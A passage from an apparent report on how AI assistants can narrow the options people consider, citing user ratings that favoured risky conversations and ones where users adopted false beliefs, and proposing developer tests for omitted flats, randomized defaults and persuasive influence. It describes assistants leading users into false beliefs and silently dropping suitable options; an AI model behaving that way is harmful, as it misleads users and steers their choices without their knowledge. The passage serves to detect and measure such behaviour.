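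In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Approval was well below average only when there were signs, often including expressions of regret, that users had acted or judged something against their own values. Users chose which conversations to rate, so the sample isn't typical, and the ratings can't show whether they would have preferred a different answer.

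### Tests a developer could run

User ratings are a poor way to find out whether an assistant is narrowing what people consider. Someone who asks for a list of flats has no reason to complain about it if they never learn that it left out a suitable one. A developer would need to test for such omissions directly.

One way to test whether an assistant's suggestions reflect the user's needs is to make the same request many times and compare the lists, then change the needs and compare again. Suppose two lists of five flats for a cyclist have four in common, and a cyclist's list and a wheelchair user's list also have four in common. The stated needs then made no more difference than chance. A list that changes at random makes the user's options depend on luck, so variety isn't good in itself. But if thousands of people with different needs all get the same five flats, the assistant is probably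 ignoring something they told it.

The developer should also compare the results with a list that the assistant didn't produce, such as every flat on a public register that meets the user's requirements. If a flat never appears in n independent lists, its chance of appearing in any given list could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence), which is 7.5% for 40 lists and 1.25% for 240. For each suitable flat that is missing, the developer can add details to the request until the flat appears. If it appears only when the request names the street, few users will find it. The developer can also check whether the missing flats have something in common, such as low rents.

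A developer can test a default's influence by assigning it at random. Suppose 70% of users renew their insurance when renewal is the default, and 43% renew when the default is to let it lapse. At least 27% of users get whichever outcome the developer set. Letting users override the default with one tap would show how much of this 27-point gap is due to effort. Telling some users that the default was random would show how much is due to users taking it as a recommendation. If a large gap remains, the assistant should ask users to choose.

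Finally, the developer can ask people, after they choose, to name an option the assistant left out and explain why it was omitted. Ruth might answer that the assistant dropped the flats more than half an hour from work. If she can't name anything, she may believe that the five flats were the only ones available. The assistant could then tell her how many it left out and why, and offer to show them. Since labels did little to weaken the persuasive chatbot's influence, the developer should also check whether people who get this explanation look at the other flats, and whether any of them rent one.
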